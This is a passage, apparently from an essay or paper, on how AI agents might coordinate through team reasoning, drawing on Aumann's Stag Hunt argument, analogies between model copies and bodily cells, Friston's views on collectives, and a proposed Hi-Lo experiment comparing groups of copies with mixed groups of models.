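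However, talk is not always enough. Gold and Colman report an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about the Stag Hunt. A hunter who plans to hunt hares still prefers the other to hunt the stag, because that raises his own payoff from 7 to 8. He would therefore promise to hunt the stag whether or not he planned to, so the other learns nothing from the promise. An AI agent with access to another agent's weights and prompt could run a copy of it and see what it does. This could provide the confidence that team reasoning requires, if the copy saw exactly what the original sees.

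Copies of a model are more like the cells of a body when they work on one task for one developer than when they negotiate for rival firms. Cells descend from one original and have little to compete over. Copies also have a common origin, but shared weights don't give them the same goal. Copies that negotiate for rival firms have opposite aims, and either firm can replace its copy without affecting the other copy.

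Some conditions may be harder for AI agents to meet than for animals. An animal's body keeps its boundary for years, while a developer can assemble a team of agents for one job, replace half of them and delete the team the same day. Copies of one model also bring less variety, and Friston and colleagues expect a collective to need diverse members. The friends in the dark room learned about the elephant because they touched different parts of it. Friston and colleagues mention fine-tuned copies of one model as a possible form of evolution among AI systems, but doubt that this has much to do with agents that update one another's beliefs.

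Researchers could separate some of these influences by having groups of copies of one model, and mixed groups of equally capable models, play Hi-Lo many times. Only some groups would be able to send messages. If the better outcome changed and the groups of copies switched to it together while the mixed groups kept choosing the old one, similarity would have made the difference. If every group with messages switched, communication would be the more likely explanation.
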